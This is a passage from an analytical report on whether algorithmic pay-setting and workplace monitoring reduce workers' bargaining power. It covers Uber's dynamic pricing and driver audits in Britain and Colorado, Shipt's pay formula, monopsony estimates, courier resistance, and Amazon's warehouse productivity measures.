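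Uber has called the suggestion that it varies pay by profiling its users "completely unfounded", and Dubal says there is no way to judge whether that is accurate. She notes that drivers sitting next to each other have since documented different offers for the same ride. This is consistent with Uber estimating the lowest pay each driver will accept, but Uber could also produce such differences by testing prices at random. Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination covers both practices, as well as higher fares in busy areas, so evidence of it is not always evidence that a firm is estimating what each worker will accept.

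Personalized pay may also make it harder for workers to act together. Dubal spent more than eight years studying Uber and Lyft drivers who were organizing, mostly around San Francisco. Many wondered what they were doing wrong, or what others had figured out. One of them, a Syrian refugee with five children, slept in his car between shifts and was about to lose it because he could not keep up the payments. He kept driving partly because friends had shown him screenshots of higher earnings, and he thought he might still work out how they did it. He blamed himself for low pay he might otherwise have seen as a grievance shared with other drivers.

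Companies can divide people this way without sophisticated software. *When Big Brother Is Your Boss*, an opinion piece in The Nation, describes how the meat company Tyson Foods gave chicken farmers individual terms and barred them by contract from comparing their pay. It predicts that unless somebody stops the trend, people will accept constantly changing, individual wages as normal within ten years.

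### Whether personalized pay is spreading beyond gig work

In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón reviewed 500 vendors of AI products for managing workers. They judged 20 of them, or 4%, to be at high risk of enabling algorithmic wage discrimination. Five made products for customer service, four for health care, one for delivery, one for manufacturing, and nine for use across several industries. Sixteen of the 20 linked their products directly to payroll or human resources systems. Most of the products didn't show workers the data or logic behind their pay, and only a few had a built-in way to contest a decision.

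The review shows that employers outside gig work can buy software capable of adjusting individual pay, and that the vendors' customers include large companies such as Intuit and Colgate-Palmolive. But this does not prove that any customer uses the software to set pay, and some may have bought it for other purposes, such as analyzing calls. Dubal and Negrón write that some products "very likely" result in automated wage calculations, and they use the word "suspect" when describing how customers use others. They did not compare anyone's pay before and after an employer adopted the software.

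Many of these products also seem to affect pay differently from the system in the three-driver example. They score performance, and the scores can affect bonuses or pay tiers. Dubal's 2023 article distinguishes two kinds of pay. The first depends on productivity alone, and she finds it mostly among employees. The second also uses supply, demand and personal data to minimize labor costs, and is most common in on-demand work. A bonus for handling calls quickly is closer to the efficiency-wage model, because it rewards effort the firm can now see. The firm doesn't need to know how little the worker would accept.

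Firmer evidence shows that at least one large employer has used AI in pay decisions. Fordham Law News reports that unionized IBM staff in Japan complained in 2020 that the company would not explain how it used AI to help evaluate them and decide on raises. In a later settlement, IBM agreed to tell the union which 40 categories of data were involved. The case shows that secrecy about pay can become a bargaining issue outside gig work, but not that the system lowered anyone's pay.

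### What would count against this view

This view makes two claims, that workers are losing leverage and that firms still need them, and different evidence would count against each.

The claim that workers lose leverage would be weaker if closely monitored workers generally earned more without working harder than they wanted to, or if they could easily move to employers who monitored less. The first is possible in Skott and Guy's model, because workers gain when substitution is easy enough. Individual pay-setting would look less important if drivers got the same offer for the same trip at the same time, or if differences in offers were unrelated to how readily each driver had accepted low offers before. Because average pay can stay the same while drivers lose, researchers would have to compare individual offers, ideally including those drivers refused.

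The claim that firms still need their workers would be wrong if production continued without them. A ride-hailing company that kept carrying passengers in driverless cars while its drivers were on strike would no longer depend on them in that city. An earlier sign could be that a company stopped replacing drivers who quit and still completed as many trips. A fall in pay alone would not be enough to refute the claim, as the earlier bargaining example showed.

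The harder case for this view is a firm whose workers could still stop production this year by striking, but which is training AI on records of their work so that it will need them less.

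## The view that the software causes no general loss of worker leverage

Scholars who see algorithmic management as exploitation assume that workers have lost something to the software. Two groups of economists doubt this. One group studied Uber's records and found that drivers gain a good deal from working whenever they like. The other, at American think tanks that favor stronger unions, agrees that workers have lost leverage but blames policy rather than technology.

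### What flexible hours are worth to drivers

Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, estimated how much drivers gain from choosing their hours. They used hourly records from September 2015 to April 2016 for about 197,000 US drivers on UberX, the service in which people drive their own or rented cars, to infer each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept to drive in a given hour. If she drives when she can expect $15 an hour but stays home when she can expect $25, her reservation wage must be higher the second time, perhaps because a child is ill.

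Suppose a driver can earn $20 an hour all afternoon. Her reservation wage is $10 in the first hour, $14 in the second and $28 in the third, when she has to collect her son from school. If she can choose her hours, she drives for two of them and gains $10 + $6 = $16 over her reservation wages, which is 40% of the $40 she earns. If she must work all three hours or none, she loses $8 on the last hour, and her gain falls to $8.

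Drivers' estimated gains came to about 40% of their pay, more than twice what they would have gained from less flexible work at the same rates. If they had been required to set their schedules a month ahead, most would have gained almost nothing. With eight-hour taxi shifts, they would have worked fewer than 5 hours a week instead of about 15.

Being able to log off also gives drivers some leverage over Uber. By the same estimates, a 10% cut in hourly pay would lead these drivers to offer about 17% fewer hours, a much stronger response than most labor studies find. The response was weaker among people who drove 40 hours a week or more, since they cannot work only the best-paid hours.

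But a large gain can weaken a driver's position too. Someone who earns well above her reservation wage has more to lose if Uber cuts her off, and Uber can take part of the gain by paying her less. If pay in the example falls to $16 an hour, the driver still works the first two hours and gains $6 + $2 = $8, the same as from the fixed three-hour shift at $20. She could therefore value the flexible job as much as the fixed one even though it pays a fifth less per hour. Chen and colleagues themselves describe uncertain and possibly low pay as a consequence of letting drivers work whenever they want.

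The comparison between flexible and rigid hours also leaves the rest of Uber's system unchanged, though a platform could offer flexible hours and still show drivers every fare in advance. Because these drivers had chosen Uber, they probably cared more about flexibility than most workers do.

Uber supplied the data. One of the four authors worked for the company, and another was a former employee who still held stock options. Uber could check how the paper presented confidential information, but it had no right to dispute the findings. Chen and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019.

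### How new drivers offset fare changes

Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied what happened to drivers' earnings when Uber changed its base fares. They followed 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017, when Uber changed these fares at different times in different cities.

After a 10% increase in the base fare, drivers at first earned more per hour. They then began to work longer hours, while passengers took fewer trips, so the share of working time that drivers spent carrying passengers fell by about 7%. The average surge multiplier, which raises fares when demand is high, fell by about 2%. Together these changes nearly cancel the increase (1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 ≈ 1.00). Within about eight weeks, hourly earnings were no longer clearly different from before. The estimated lasting gain was 0.7%, with a margin of error that included zero. *Labor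 Market Equilibration*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the fading of the gain mainly to drivers' freedom to choose their hours and to how easily new drivers can join.

The reverse happens when Uber cuts fares. Drivers offer fewer hours, and those who remain are busier until hourly earnings recover. A skeptic can conclude that Uber controls the fare but can't control hourly earnings for long. Those earnings would then depend on what other work drivers could get, and little on the app.

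Drivers still lose from a fare cut even when their earnings recover, because they carry passengers for more of each hour to take home about the same money. Hall and colleagues conclude that fare increases in this period left drivers better off and passengers worse off. Uber could have capped the number of drivers but did not, and this easy entry also weakens drivers' leverage, because new recruits compete away most of any raise and can replace anyone who quits.

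Hall and Knoepfle were employees and shareholders of Uber, and Horton's wife had been both. Uber did not review the manuscript before they released it. The age of the data matters more than these ties, because neither study covers the dynamic pricing that researchers have since audited. In both studies, drivers received a fixed share of a metered fare, and Uber typically kept 20% to 30% of the customer's payment.

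Ride-hailing may also have given some workers a better fallback. The economist Katharine Abraham and her co-authors found that people who had lost their jobs saw driving for a ride-hailing service as much more attractive than driving a taxi. Existing taxi drivers' earnings fell after ride-hailing arrived in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, but fell less or not at all in more heavily regulated cities. The same technology therefore had different effects under different rules, as the think-tank economists would expect.

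### Milder systems and safer work

The management scholar Lindsey Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that most of the people she talks to in app-based jobs enjoy them or at least prefer them to their alternatives. She calls these "good bad jobs". Drivers may interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times in a shift of a dozen rides, and in many of these interactions they make a small but real choice, such as whether to decline a trip or move to a busier area. Cameron thinks these choices help to keep drivers online, which is what the company wants, and make it harder to see what is wrong with the job. Drivers can therefore sincerely like the work and still have little influence over its terms.

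Some systems are also gentler than Uber's. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) cites research that describes a "lenient" form of algorithmic management, and another study in which women doing gig work felt safer because they were monitored. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves. But the article also cites a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truckers broke the limits on driving hours less often but crashed more. Where monitoring makes work safer, workers benefit, but they don't gain leverage, because safety isn't something they can withhold from their employer.

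### Whether monitoring raises performance

Employers often hope that monitoring will make staff more productive, and higher output could pay for higher wages. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review for the 2025 volume of a psychology annual, found that monitoring's overall effect on performance "appears neutral". A meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid (2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people, from laboratories, call centers, offices and police patrols. According to Scientific American, the meta-analysis found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance, but linked monitoring to more stress.

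König told the magazine that workers may try harder for a while and then go back to their usual routines. Others find workarounds, such as tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. Many companies also collect data without a plan for using it.

These findings weaken the argument that monitoring benefits everyone by raising output, since without extra output there is nothing extra to share. They also raise doubts about how much control firms get from the monitoring they pay for. A company that never looks at its data is no better at catching people who slack off, so it has no reason to expect more effort at lower pay. The findings are hard to reconcile with Skott and Guy's model, in which monitored workers' effort rises by a third or more.

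They fit the efficiency-wage model better, in which monitoring lowers pay while effort stays the same, so a study of performance would find no effect. The outcomes Ravid covers range from task performance to stress and job satisfaction but do not include pay, so they cannot rule out this kind of loss.

An average of zero can also hide effects in particular workplaces. In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, the productivity of top performers dropped by nearly 20% when they were allowed to switch off the monitoring software without being told why, but not when they learned that this was a reward for good work. The software had helped keep these workers' output up, but a manager could get the same result without it by presenting its removal as a reward.

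### Whether weak institutions explain the loss

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) make the fullest case against blaming technology. They argue that American workers lost leverage because unions declined, the minimum wage failed to keep up with prices, and policymakers tolerated high unemployment. Workers find it harder to act together without a union, and they have worse alternatives to their current job when jobs are scarce.

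Bivens and Zipperer also think that most employers have some monopsony power, the power to pay less than a competitive wage because workers cannot easily move elsewhere. Changing jobs can mean a new commute, new childcare and new health insurance, so a worker may accept a modest pay cut instead of leaving. Unions and minimum wages limit how far employers can exploit this power.

In an earlier EPI paper, *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, Mishel and Bivens (2021) tried to measure these causes. From 1979 to 2017, the hourly compensation of the median US worker grew about 43 percentage points less than productivity. They attribute 55% of this gap to excessive unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and globalization on terms that favored corporations, and another 20% to changes such as outsourcing and agreements that stop people from joining a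 competitor. For the lowest-paid workers, they mostly blame unemployment and the falling real value of the minimum wage.

The timing of wage growth also supports this view. In the late 1990s, the internet spread and productivity growth accelerated, yet most workers got healthy raises because unemployment was low. Low-wage workers gained again in the tight labor market of 2021–2023. By then, eight of the ten largest private US employers were tracking individual workers' productivity, according to a 2022 New York Times investigation. The tracking did not stop low-wage workers in general from gaining, though they might have gained more without it.

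Bivens and Zipperer apply the same reasoning to hiring software. In the mid-2010s, employers often programmed it to reject anyone who had been out of work for six months. Banning this practice might have helped one unemployed applicant at the expense of another, but there would still have been too few jobs.

The technological explanation that EPI mainly argues against is that computers raised demand for graduates and lowered it for everyone else, a view many economists held. Bivens and Zipperer reply that the pay advantage of graduates has hardly changed since 2010, despite all the new technology. This is good evidence against that theory of who gets paid more, but it does little to show whether software lets firms pay less for the same effort. Mishel and Bivens did not include monitoring among the causes they measured.

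Bivens and Zipperer concede that cheaper monitoring could lower wages without raising productivity. Their main example is trucking, which Guy and Skott had used to show how tracking reduces workers' power. Many truckers wait unpaid for hours at ports. The device that tracks their driving could also prove how long they waited, so Bivens and Zipperer conclude that employers leave this time unpaid because they have the power to. They imagine that the powerful Teamsters union of the 1950s would have kept the device out of the trucks.

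This last point is a plausible guess. The push to deregulate trucking and weaken its unions began in the 1970s, before satellite tracking, so tracking did not start the decline in truckers' leverage, but it could have made the decline worse.

Weak institutions and new tools can also reduce worker leverage together. In the efficiency-wage example, a union contract that held pay at $18,000 would have kept the software from lowering it to $15,000. The loss required both the software and the lack of a union, so evidence that unions matter is not evidence that the software had no effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Worker-centered policy recommendations in an era of AI*, issued with three other organizations, comes close to this view, holding that AI has "exacerbated longstanding problems" at work and that employers' greater power lets them use it this way.

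Stronger bargaining is a remedy only while firms need workers. At a May 2026 webinar of the Economic Policy Institute (2026), Bivens and Zipperer described their alarm about AI as "pretty low" because American institutions for sharing growth were already weak before AI. Asked what to do if AI did devalue labor, they said ownership would have to be redistributed. They think Drago and Laine's forecast is unlikely, but they would not expect unions alone to solve the problem if it came true.

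### What the skeptics' view predicts

If Hall and colleagues are right about driver entry, hourly earnings after expenses should recover within a few months when a platform changes how it pays drivers. A lasting fall would be evidence against their view, unless the drivers' other job prospects had also worsened.

If the institutional explanation is right, the same software should do more harm in some places than in others. A warehouse with a strong union, or in a town with plenty of other jobs, should be able to install tracking without pay falling or the pace becoming punishing. If workers there lost as much as workers with no union and no other jobs nearby, researchers would have to consider whether the software plays a larger role.

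A stricter version of the view, that the software adds nothing, is easier to disprove. It predicts that similar nonunion warehouses should treat workers about equally well with or without tracking, and that shop workers' shifts should be equally erratic whether a manager or a program sets them. If König is right that people get used to monitoring, any increase in pace should also fade after the first months, unless the firm keeps dismissing workers who slow down.

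## Do gig platforms' algorithms take leverage from drivers?

Hall and colleagues' data end before Uber separated drivers' pay from passengers' fares, as it has now done in Britain and much of the United States. Working out who gains from Uber's current pricing therefore requires newer evidence.

### From request to payment

A trip starts when a passenger enters a destination and the app quotes a price. According to Uber, this price reflects the best route and expected traffic, and can rise when many people want rides and few drivers are free.

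Uber then picks a driver, who is not always the closest one, because it matches nearby passengers and drivers as a batch to cut the average wait. Suppose one car is two minutes from Ana and three from Ben, and another is four minutes from Ana and twelve from Ben. If the first car goes to Ana and the second to Ben, the average wait is seven minutes. Swapping the cars cuts it to three and a half. The first car's driver sees only the trip she gets, and a driver who gets no trip cannot tell why.

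The chosen driver sees what the trip pays and has a few seconds to accept it. If she accepts, she normally gets that amount. In Britain, Uber recalculates it in some cases, such as when the trip takes at least 20% and at least ten minutes longer than estimated.

Uber keeps the difference between the passenger's price and the driver's pay, leaving aside tips, tolls and some taxes and fees. Uber's *How can pricing serve riders and drivers?* calls this difference the service fee and says it varies from trip to trip. In a notice to Romanian drivers, Uber said that the fee may, for example, be lower when the pickup takes longer than usual, and higher in an area with many drivers but few requests.

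A British driver therefore knows what a trip will pay her, but not what the passenger paid. Uber forbids drivers to ask. Around the end of 2024 it began showing them its average share of fares for the week, but still not its share of each fare.

Under Uber's older British system, the fare depended on distance and time, and Uber took 20% of it, later 25%. At the 25% rate, if Uber charged a passenger £4 more, the driver got £3 of that. Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. It can now charge the passenger £4 more and pay the driver nothing extra. On some trips, it pays the driver more than the passenger's whole fare.

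### The Oxford audit of Uber in the UK

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied how this change affected drivers, using records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers from 2016 to 2024. The researchers, computer scientists at Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers. Drivers authorized the group to request their data from Uber, which had to provide it under data protection law. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver, including the passenger fares that the app did not show. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their times.

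They calculated hourly pay in two ways. The first, which Uber uses, counts only the time a driver spends carrying a passenger or driving to a pickup. The second also counts time spent logged in and waiting for a trip, as a British employment tribunal did when it ruled on drivers' status.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
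| Driver's share of the fare, mean | 75% | 75% |
| Driver's share of the fare, median | 75% | 71% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of trip time | £8.47 | £11.70 |

*The pay figures compare the year before February 2023 with the year after, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' expenses. The surplus figures compare January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024.*

Hourly pay including waiting time fell by 14%, but hourly pay excluding it fell by only 3%. Dividing the first pay rate by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time drivers spent on trips or on the way to them. That share fell from 60% to 53%. If it had stayed at 60%, hourly pay including waiting would have dropped only to about £21.50, so nearly four-fifths of the loss came from longer waits rather than lower pay for the work itself. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting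 than with passengers in the car.

The averages include drivers who joined and left at different times, so Binns and colleagues also looked at 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, and the group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. They describe this as a larger drop than the one among all drivers, but the drop in the printed figures is smaller, at 8%, perhaps because these figures, unlike the others, are not adjusted for inflation.

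Drivers who lost pay and drivers who gained had similar earnings before the change, and similar experience and hours. Drivers who kept up their pay tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered. Uber may reward drivers who accept more, or drivers may accept more because they get better offers.

Drivers who joined after the change also earned more per hour than existing drivers. This would happen if Uber started people on good offers and lowered those offers as it learned how little each driver would accept, as in the three-driver example earlier, but also if it paid bonuses to recruits. In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behavior. This comes closer to personalized offers than Uber's public denials suggest, but it could mean sending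 airport trips to drivers who like them.

The audit tested how predictable pay was, which gives some indication of how much room there is for personal pricing. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. One trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, so what drivers had learned about good times and places was suddenly of little use. But a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips.

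The new system was a shock, but drivers could in principle learn its patterns. Trip features still explained most of the variation in pay. Because long trips pay far more than short ones under any system, a difference of a pound or two between drivers could easily go unnoticed in the variation that trip features don't explain.

### How a steady average can hide a larger cut

Uber says its share of fares has been stable for years, and the audit also found that the mean share was stable. But the amount Uber kept per hour of trip time rose by 38%. Both can be true, as shown by two hypothetical trips, one with a £10 fare and the other with a £40 fare.

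| | Driver's share before | Driver gets | Driver's share after | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 trip | 75% | £7.50 | 90% | £9 |
| £40 trip | 75% | £30 | 60% | £24 |
| Both | mean 75% | £37.50 | mean 75% | £33 |

The driver's average share is 75% in both cases, because the average gives a £10 trip the same weight as a £40 trip. But she takes home £4.50 less, and Uber's cut of total fares rises from 25% (£12.50) to 34% (£17).

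Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Uber's share tended to be larger when passengers paid more per minute, and on the trips where its share was largest, drivers also earned fewer pounds per minute. Drivers' median share fell, but their mean share did not, because Uber paid some drivers more than the whole fare for a trip. Only 46% of drivers kept an average share of 75% or more.

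### How far to trust the figures

The 258 drivers were volunteers from a UK workforce of about 100,000. They had signed up with a group that campaigns against Uber's pay practices, so they may have had more trouble with the company than most drivers. The split between men and women is similar to that of other drivers, but the volunteers are somewhat younger.

The audit also cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same months. They have stronger evidence that dynamic pricing caused Uber's share to vary from trip to trip, since a fixed commission would keep that share the same on every trip.

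The surplus figure needs the most caution. Uber's files lacked usable fares for the year after February 2022, so the baseline runs from January 2020 to that month, a period when the pandemic disrupted travel and prices. The paper reports no adjustment for inflation, although British prices rose steeply between the two periods. "Surplus" here means what remains after paying the driver, before Uber's other costs. The calculation also uses the full fare even when Uber gave the passenger a discount, so it overstates what Uber collected on those trips.

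Uber rejected the study. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company calls some of its claims "totally false" and points out that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) also quotes Uber as saying that UK drivers took home more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from the year before. That doesn't contradict the audit, because total earnings can rise when more people drive, even if each of them earns less per hour. Seeing the pay in advance helps a driver turn down bad trips, which she could not do in the years Rosenblat and Stark described, but she still doesn't learn whether Uber could have paid more.

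Worker Info Exchange has claimed more than the audit supports. It estimates that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025, but according to TaxiPoint, it based this estimate on a worldwide rise in Uber's commission from 20% to 30%. The audit found that the average commission in Britain had stayed at 25%.

### Evidence from Colorado and from grocery delivery

American data on Uber's share suggest a different conclusion. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a tool with a Colorado drivers' union to measure the take rate, the share of a customer's payment that a platform keeps. The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts held records of 76,625 Uber trips from 2017 to 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71 per trip, and Uber kept 30%.

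Uber's take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021–2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024. Uber seems to have brought algorithmic pay to many American cities in early 2022, so its share of these drivers' fares mostly fell after that. Its share of expensive trips also follows a different pattern from Britain's. Airport trips cost passengers $58.74 on average, more than twice the usual fare, yet Uber's average share of them was 29%, slightly below the overall figure. When demand pushed prices up, Uber's average share was 31%, although its most common share was 39%.

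These figures come from few drivers, and Calacci and colleagues left out every trip on which Uber lost money, so the true average is lower than 30%. The figures still give reason not to assume that algorithmic pay always raises the platform's cut. But a take rate only measures how the platform and driver split a fare, and drivers who keep a larger share of each fare can still earn less if they get fewer trips. *FairFare* has no figures on waiting time or hourly pay, where the British drivers lost most.

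A study of Shipt, whose workers shop for and deliver groceries, comes closer to isolating the effect of a new pay formula. Shipt used to pay workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the groceries, but in 2020 it moved them to a formula that it did not publish. For *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) built a text-message bot that collected workers' screenshots of their pay, which yielded 5,271 usable orders from 140 workers. For each order under the new formula, they calculated what the old one would have paid.

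Under Shipt's new pay formula, the average worker got $0.57 more per order, but 42% of workers got less. Half of those who lost pay were down by at least 10%, and the same people lost week after week. Calacci and Pentland found no link between these losses and the state a worker was in, and they had no other personal data to test. They also found that Shipt had moved some workers to the new formula months before it officially took effect. *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* (Noor) reports the company's reply that average base pay had stayed consistent overall, which Calacci and Pentland do not dispute.

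The study compares what the same order would pay under the old and new formulas, so a glut of workers or a drop in demand cannot explain the gap. Differences in effort could, because Shipt described the new formula as based on effort and the workers who lost may have had easier orders. Even so, Shipt changed everyone's pay unilaterally, and two in five workers lost money in a way they could hardly have detected alone. The workers studied did not lose on average, so the study is better evidence that Shipt could set terms without bargaining than that it used this power to cut its wage bill.

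### How easily workers can go elsewhere

Economists measure an employer's power over pay, called monopsony power, more directly by estimating how many workers it would lose if it paid less. The fewer workers who would leave after a 10% pay cut, for example, the more monopsony power the employer has.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated how much the supply of labor on Amazon's Mechanical Turk responds to pay. They used machine learning to compare similar tasks that paid different amounts in a large set of listings, and they reanalyzed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, so a client who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the labor on offer.

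In the textbook model, an employer that maximizes profit pays a worker the fraction ε/(1 + ε) of what she brings in, where ε is the elasticity. With ε = 0.1, that is about 9%. Few clients may pay that little, but the formula implies that they have a surprising amount of power for a market where a worker can switch clients with a click.

Uber drivers seem much more willing than Mechanical Turk workers to stop working when pay falls. Chen and colleagues' estimate for drivers implies an elasticity of about 1.7, and the same formula gives 1.7/2.7, or 63%. The comparison is rough because it compares one client on a platform with a whole platform, but it suggests that the Mechanical Turk figure should not be applied to drivers.

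Both estimates measure how much power an employer had at a single point in time, so they can't show whether algorithms took leverage away from workers. The clients on Mechanical Turk might have had as much power even if the platform's only software had been a list of tasks.

### How workers push back

A driver can refuse a trip, and if enough drivers refuse it, the platform has to pay more or leave the passenger without a ride. But the drivers who met the Oxford researchers were unsure how refusing would affect them. One described turning down two trips, getting no offers for a while, and wondering whether the system was withholding them. He would then take the next offer whether it suited him or not, so the worry weakened his position even if he was wrong about the algorithm.

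Food couriers have had some success with refusing orders, according to platform managers. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers at ten food and grocery delivery platforms. On one platform, couriers noticed that the fee for an order rose when they kept rejecting it, so they held out for more. The company responded by capping the fee at £45. If couriers kept rejecting an order for 15 minutes, the company told the customer that nobody was available.

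One manager described the couriers as misusing a badly set up system. An economist might call it bargaining, because the couriers withheld something the company needed and the price rose until the company decided it would rather lose the order than pay more.

Some couriers also used tactics that are harder to defend, such as faking their location, running several accounts, or marking meals as delivered and keeping them. Couriers at one platform kept the meals from about 2% of orders until it made them enter a code from the customer, which cut the rate by nine-tenths. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who exploit gaps in the software unwittingly help managers tighten control by showing them which gaps to close. They stress that this takes time. Managers often noticed a trick only after a week or two, sometimes by luck, and platforms focused mainly on growth let some tricks go on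 for years.

Logging off together is closer to a strike, and the managers' accounts of it are discouraging for workers. One manager recalled a courier strike just before Valentine's Day that cost the company "like 13k", which he called peanuts. Most strikes involved small groups, and platforms had prepared for them. When couriers are scarce, one company's software automatically removes busy restaurants from the app, so that customers order less and fewer are let down. Some platforms stop updating their software during a strike, in case a fault makes it look as though the strikers brought the service down.

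Software that automatically removes restaurants directly reduces couriers' leverage, because the company loses less when they withhold their work. But if every courier in a city stayed home, the app would have no restaurants left to show. Managers worried more about publicity and investors than about lost orders, and some said they negotiated with couriers or unions to prevent strikes. This evidence all comes from managers, who have reason to make strikes sound harmless, and none of them was speaking about ride-hailing.

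Dynamic pricing may have made it less rewarding for ride-hailing drivers to log off together. Under a fixed commission, when a shortage of drivers raised fares, drivers' pay rose in proportion. Now Uber decides how much of the higher fare to pass on to them.

Workers have also pooled their records, as the drivers in the British and Colorado studies did. Hundreds of drivers together can tell whether a bad week was bad luck, which a single driver cannot, and they can take the result to legislators. The Colorado union failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023, and some of its organizers thought legislators had trusted the companies because only the companies had numbers. The union tried again with the *FairFare* data. Since February 2025, Colorado law has required platforms to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received.

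The researchers are cautious about crediting their data for the law, since they could not trace any of its wording to their reports. Organizers found single trips on which Uber kept 80% or more especially useful as evidence. The averages were sometimes awkward, because the drivers who answered had guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares when it actually took 33%. The law gives drivers information but sets no minimum pay or cap on the take rate, so they still have to find a way to use what they learn.

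Data can also help individual drivers. In *FareShare*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) worked with Washington State's largest drivers' union to build a tool that estimates the wages a driver lost while wrongly shut out of the app, so that she can claim them back.

### Whether too many drivers explain the fall in pay

The British drivers attributed their longer waits to Uber's recruiting, and one of them spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". When more drivers share the same trips, each of them waits longer and earns less per hour, even at a taxi firm that uses no software. This explanation fits the audit well, since most of the fall in pay came from waiting.

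In the bargaining formula, pay can fall this way even if the two sides split the gains as before. If the worker in the earlier example generates $26 an hour instead of $30 because of longer waits, her pay falls from $22 to $14 + ½ × $12 = $20. But the firm's part also drops, from $8 to $6.

Uber does not appear to have shared the drivers' loss. Its surplus per hour of trip time rose by 38%, while the busy part of a logged-in hour shrank by about 12%, so its surplus per logged-in hour would be roughly a fifth higher. This estimate combines figures from different periods, and inflation may account for much of the rise.

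Crowding also cannot explain why Uber takes a bigger share of expensive trips. Under the old commission, it would have kept 25% of a £40 fare however many drivers were waiting. It could have raised the commission for everyone, as it had before, but every driver would have noticed. Dynamic pricing let it take a bigger share of expensive trips without setting a single rate that drivers could protest against.

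The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Crowding weakens drivers' leverage, and Uber has little reason to limit their number when it doesn't pay them to wait. Its Romanian notice says that the fee may be higher in these conditions. A surplus of drivers gives the company an opportunity to take a higher fee, and the software lets it do so trip by trip. Pricing could also have caused some of the waiting. If Uber charged passengers more and kept most of the increase, some passengers would have taken fewer trips, leaving drivers idle even if no new drivers had joined.

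Researchers could separate these causes by comparing London with other British cities during the months in 2023 when only London had dynamic pricing, much as Hall and colleagues compared American cities. They would need the rollout dates, which Uber has not published, and data on many more drivers from outside London.

Until then, the fall from £22.20 to £19.06 is weak evidence that algorithms took leverage from drivers, because crowding alone could have caused most of it. The shift in who gets the money from expensive trips is better evidence, though the Colorado data do not clearly show the same shift. On Hall and colleagues' account, hourly earnings should have recovered within a few months, but British drivers' average pay was still lower over the whole following year. If people kept joining despite the lower pay, either their other options had become worse or they could not tell beforehand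 what the job would pay.

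## Do warehouse monitoring and automated scheduling take leverage from employees?

Warehouse workers and shop assistants usually earn an hourly wage, so their employers cannot cut their pay job by job as a ride-hailing platform might, but they can demand faster work or change how many hours they offer from week to week. Warehouses use scanners and productivity targets to control the pace, and many shops use forecasting software to set the hours.

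### From a scan to a warning

In an Amazon warehouse, nearly everything has a barcode, including the shelves, the plastic bins and the workers' badges. A worker logs in by scanning her badge. If her job is stowing, she then scans each item and the shelf where she puts it. The system records the time of every scan, so it can calculate how fast she works and detect when she stops.

The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) describes what Amazon does with these records. Staff working for the committee's chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon itself supplied 285 documents. The staff found three main measures:

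- Rate is the number of items a worker handles per hour. Workers reported targets of up to 350 an hour for stowing and up to 450 for picking, which means taking items off the shelves to fill orders.
- Takt time is the number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over his whole shift, including any time he spent stretching, using the restroom or dealing with a broken machine.
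- Idle time is time when a worker is logged out or inactive without a reason that Amazon accepts.

Workers who load small packages into a heat-sealing machine had the highest targets. They had to seal 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which comes to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

Amazon denies having fixed quotas. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said it bases its expectations on what each site's team achieves in a given week, and that most people meet them. It told the committee that it compares each worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and may discipline the slowest 5%. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says few workers lose their jobs this way. In 2020, the policy applied only to people working at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether that limit still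 held.

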